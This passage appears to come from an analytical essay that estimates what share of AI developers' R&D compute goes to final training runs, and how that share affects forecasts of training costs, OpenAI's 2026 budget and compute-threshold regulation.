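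Zitron reported OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, and the Financial Times verified the reporting. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, treats the figures as reported rather than filed. Research and development expense rose to $19.18 billion, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft. Zitron believes the Microsoft payments were most likely for training models, but the reported figures don't divide them between final runs and other work. If all $10.59 billion was R&D compute, OpenAI would have had to spend about $1.06 billion on final runs for them to make up a tenth of it.

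Developers could provide more direct evidence. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes compute allocation as one of three measures for tracking AI development and includes a snapshot of its own allocation. Regular reports like this from several companies would remove much of the guesswork, provided they listed final runs separately from other research and training.

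## Why the estimates differ and how they change cost forecasts

A final run can take 45% of one model's development compute and only 10% of its developer's R&D compute, because the second total is larger. Cottier and colleagues counted the compute used to develop a single model, while Denain and Wu used a company's R&D compute for a whole year. That total also includes basic research not tied to a particular model, large models the company never released, and early work on future models. These differences come from what each estimate counts, so better evidence would not remove them.

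The two studies also treat post-training differently. Denain and Wu count it as part of the final run, while Cottier and colleagues leave out fine-tuning. If Denain and Wu left out post-training too, the company shares would be even lower and the gap between the studies would be wider.

The estimates may differ partly because developers changed how they work. Cottier and colleagues applied their multiplier to models from 2020 to 2023, while the company figures cover spending in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a reason to expect a change. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then new techniques for training reasoning models made it worthwhile to expand post-training, which takes a lot of testing. Ai2's Olmo 3, which had many training stages and a final-run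 share of 18%, fits this explanation.

A simple formula connects the two estimates:

Final runs' share of R&D compute = (1 − u) ÷ development multiplier

Here u is the fraction of R&D compute that goes to anything other than developing the released models. If the multiplier was still 2.2 in 2024, OpenAI's 10% share implies that u was 78%, or $3.9 billion, which is ten times the midpoint estimate for GPT-4.5's final run. A multiplier of 4 would give a u of 60%, and Olmo 3's multiplier of 5.6 would give 44%. For MiniMax, a multiplier of 2.2 implies that u was about 50%, and the multiplier can't have averaged more than 4.4, because u can't be negative.

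Outsiders don't know u, so they can't say exactly how much of the gap comes from a change in practice. Some of it probably does, given how much testing the newer kinds of training need. But OpenAI's spending was growing so fast that work on later models could also have made up a large part of the 2024 total.

The estimates also differ because some measure shares of FLOP and others measure shares of dollars. Final runs take a larger share of FLOP than of dollars because, as Denain and Wu point out, experiments leave chips idle when jobs fail or researchers stop to debug. But idle chips can't explain the whole gap between 10% of spending and 45% of FLOP, which would require final runs to perform more than seven times as many operations per dollar as the rest of R&D. If final runs achieved 15–35% utilization, everything else would have to average about 2–5%. Reinforcement learning also lowers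 the efficiency of final runs, which makes such a large difference less likely.

### The billion-dollar forecast

Cottier and colleagues estimated from 41 frontier models that amortized hardware and energy costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. They applied this rate to GPT-4's cost of $40 million and concluded that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027.

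At 2.4 times a year, costs would grow about 28-fold in the 3.8 years from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to January 2027, reaching $1.1 billion. The ends of the interval for the growth rate give $560 million and $2.3 billion. That range covers only the uncertainty in the growth rate, and the estimate of GPT-4's cost could also be wrong by a factor of three or four.

The forecast also depends on which models are included. Excluding models trained on Google's TPUs, whose costs are harder to estimate, raises the growth rate to about 3.0-fold a year and the forecast to $2.6 billion. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, found a rate equivalent to 2.8-fold a year for the largest models, which would put the forecast at about $2.1 billion.

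A $1 billion final run implies very different totals, depending on the denominator:

| Total | Assumption | Implied amount |
|---|---|---|
| Development compute | Multiplier of 2.2 | $2.2 billion |
| Total development cost | Staff are 29–49% of the total | $3.1–4.3 billion |
| R&D compute | Final runs take 22.6%, as at MiniMax | $4.4 billion |
| R&D compute | Final runs take 12.3%, as at Z.ai | $8.1 billion |
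| R&D compute | Final runs take 10%, as at OpenAI in 2024 | $10 billion |

The development compute figure is the most straightforward, although the multiplier's interval of 1.2 to 4 gives a range of $1.2 billion to $4 billion. The figure that includes staff is probably too high. It implies $0.9–2.1 billion of pay for one model, or roughly 2,700–6,400 person-years at the 2024 study's median pay of $330,000 a year. By comparison, GPT-4's 284 contributors were equivalent to about 57 full-time people at the study's median workload. Staff would keep the same share of the cost only if spending on them grew as fast as spending on computing.

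The $10 billion estimate needs two corrections. First, the $1 billion is an amortized cost, while the 10% share is based on rental prices, which were about twice as high on average in the 2024 study. Second, the calculation compares one run with a company's spending over a whole year, when it may train several models. In 2024, GPT-4.5 accounted for about 80% of OpenAI's estimated spending on final runs. If the same were true of the $1 billion model, all the company's final runs that year would cost $1.25 billion at amortized prices, or $2.5 billion at rental prices. If final runs were 10% of R&D compute spending, that spending would be between $12.5 billion and $25 billion.

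### How the forecast compares with recent runs

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the most expensive training run for which Epoch AI has published a detailed cost estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. The 2.4-fold trend would have reached about $305 million by that date.

Part of the difference may come from the method. Epoch AI got $490 million both from rental prices and from the depreciation of purchased chips, so the earlier twofold gap between the methods does not appear here. It calculated depreciation by estimating how long the chips would stay useful and charging the run for its share of that time. The 2024 formula, applied to chips worth $30,000 each at the start of training, would give about $270 million plus roughly $40 million for energy, a total almost exactly on the trend.

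By July 2026, the trend had reached about $730 million. The record in Poleg's chart was well below that, at roughly ten times GPT-4's cost. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Published cost estimates therefore went from above the trend to below it. They leave out runs whose developers disclose too little to estimate the cost, so the true record may be higher.

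OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a likely candidate. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described it as the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026). The chips were Nvidia Blackwells, which are more powerful than the H100. OpenAI has not disclosed the run's length or cost. At $3.50 per chip-hour, running 100,000 chips for about four months would cost $1 billion, so the forecast is plausible but unconfirmed.

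Developers have sometimes expected costs to grow faster. Cottier and colleagues cite a 2024 interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected companies to spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. The midpoint estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024, is $390 million.

### What happens when the share changes

Anyone who uses the 2.4-fold growth of final runs to forecast R&D spending assumes that the final runs' share stays constant. Since R&D compute equals final-run spending divided by that share, the general rule is:

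Growth of R&D compute = growth of final-run spending × old share ÷ new share

If final-run spending grows 2.4-fold while its share falls from 20% to 10%, R&D compute grows 4.8-fold.

OpenAI's experience in 2025 shows why the assumption is risky. The company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and Epoch AI estimated about $9 billion for 2025, based on projections reported by The Information. Yet Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5, OpenAI's main new model in 2025, used less compute for its final training run than GPT-4.5, even though it did better at many useful tasks, such as coding.

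Epoch AI's rough estimate is that new post-training techniques could let a developer cut pre-training compute by a factor of ten without losing performance. In its example, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train needs only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training, so the final run costs about a ninth as much. The whole project might not cost less, because developing the techniques takes many experiments.

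OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experimental compute and perhaps training data to do so while under competitive pressure to release something. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

If OpenAI's total spending on final runs had stayed at $480 million while R&D compute spending rose to $9 billion, the share spent on final runs would have fallen from 9.6% to 5.3%. To keep the share at 9.6%, OpenAI would have had to spend about $860 million on final runs. If GPT-5's final run cost less than GPT-4.5's $390 million, the other models' final runs would have had to cost more than $470 million. That is possible, but it would be a sharp increase from 2024, when the final runs for all models other than GPT-4.5 cost about $90 million together.

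The $9 billion was a projection, but later figures are similar. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute that year about evenly between R&D and inference, which would make its spending on R&D compute about $8 billion.

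Epoch AI thought final runs had shrunk only temporarily. Post-training had been so small that developers could multiply it many times without adding much to the total, but if it kept growing at that rate, it would soon make up most of a run's cost. Epoch AI therefore predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The size of GPT-6 Astra's cluster suggests that the prediction was right. The final runs' share of OpenAI's R&D compute may have risen again in 2026, but only if spending on final runs grew faster than spending on the rest of R&D.

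### OpenAI's 2026 budget

The same shares can turn a company's budget into an estimate of what it spends on final runs. Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. If half of that is R&D, as in 2025, R&D compute is $25 billion. The implied cost of all final runs together is:

| Share of R&D compute | Final runs in 2026 |
|---|---|
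| 5.3% (OpenAI in 2025, if final-run spending stayed flat) | $1.3 billion |
| 10% (OpenAI in 2024) | $2.5 billion |
| 22.6% (MiniMax) | $5.7 billion |

The middle figure matches the top of the corrected forecast, in which a $1 billion run at amortized prices corresponds to $2.5 billion of final runs at rental prices. The match is weak confirmation because both calculations use OpenAI's 2024 share.

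The even split between R&D and inference is also a guess for 2026. R&D took a larger share of OpenAI's compute in 2024 than in 2025, and if inference's share has kept growing, R&D compute is below $25 billion. Some of the extra money also pays for higher prices rather than more computing. Epoch AI reports that the price of a chip-hour rose about 30% in early 2026. OpenAI's plans also change quickly. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that the company raised its long-run compute target by more than 40% between February and July.

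### The AI 2027 forecast

A forecaster can also assign a separate share to each use of compute and let the shares change over time. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) does this for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research during 2027. Dean calls this part of the work "a best guess not an informed forecast". The table gives the projected shares for a leading company. Its last row excludes inference for users and monitoring, which brings the result closer to a share of R&D compute.

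| Use of compute | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI systems that do research | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving users and monitoring | 35% | 30% | 17% |
| Training runs as a share of R&D | 62% | 57% | 24% |

Dean's shares for training are far higher than Epoch AI's for final runs. For OpenAI in 2024, Epoch AI's estimates put final runs at about 7% of all compute spending, including inference, compared with Dean's 40% for training runs. At Dean's 40%, training runs would account for $20 billion of OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026.

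The estimates don't divide spending into quite the same categories. Dean's reasoning for 2024 includes a pre-training run on 100,000 H100s for four months, but that would use only a little over half of the forecast's pre-training compute budget. The rest must cover other training, which could include runs that never led to a release. Even so, the 4% for experiments looks low beside the much larger shares in Ai2's and Kyutai's records. Epoch AI gives only a single total for OpenAI's other R&D, so its figures can't show whether 4% is too low.

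Dean's forecast is more useful for the trend it predicts than for its starting figure. As AI systems do more of the research, they produce more ideas to test, and Dean expects the compute for testing them to become the bottleneck. In the forecast, training's share of R&D compute falls from 57% in 2026 to 24% in late 2027, so R&D compute would grow about 2.4 times as much as the compute for training runs. A forecast that assumed a constant share would underestimate late-2027 R&D compute by more than half.

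There are early signs of this kind of spending. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That pace can't last long, and the finding doesn't show how large the spending is relative to OpenAI's final runs. But this use counts as R&D compute, and it barely existed when Cottier and colleagues made their estimate.

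### What followers can skip

If most R&D compute goes to finding out what works, a company that learns what works from someone else can save much of that compute. According to Denain and Wu, a follower can learn by reading publications, hearing rumors, training on a leading model's outputs or studying its behavior. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. They reason that followers should therefore spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs.

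MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction, but without its video models its share is about the same as Z.ai's 12.3%, which is close to OpenAI's 9.6% and so doesn't clearly fit. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models to train on them. Z.ai's GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, which is very weak evidence that Z.ai learned from Claude too. Denain and Wu put little weight on this because the model could have picked up the habit from AI-written text on the web.

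The share is also an imperfect test of the argument, because a follower that trains on a leader's outputs may need a smaller final run as well as fewer experiments. If both costs fell by half, the company would spend half as much, but the final run's share of the total would stay the same. Z.ai's low share is therefore compatible with large savings.

The differences between the shares change the forecast substantially, even when the cost of the final runs is fixed. A company that spends $500 million on final runs would need $5 billion of R&D compute at a 10% share, $4.1 billion at Z.ai's share and $2.2 billion at MiniMax's. The lowest figure is still more than four times the cost of the final runs, so the evidence doesn't support the idea that a follower can catch up for the price of the final run alone.

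Denain and Wu add that people who discuss compute thresholds, the levels of computing above which a rule applies to a model, often count only the final run. Under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a developer whose final run uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP stays below it, even if its R&D as a whole uses ten times as much. Such a threshold can also cover a weaker model and miss a stronger one. A threshold between the training compute of GPT-5 and that of GPT-4.5 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, the newer model that outperformed it.
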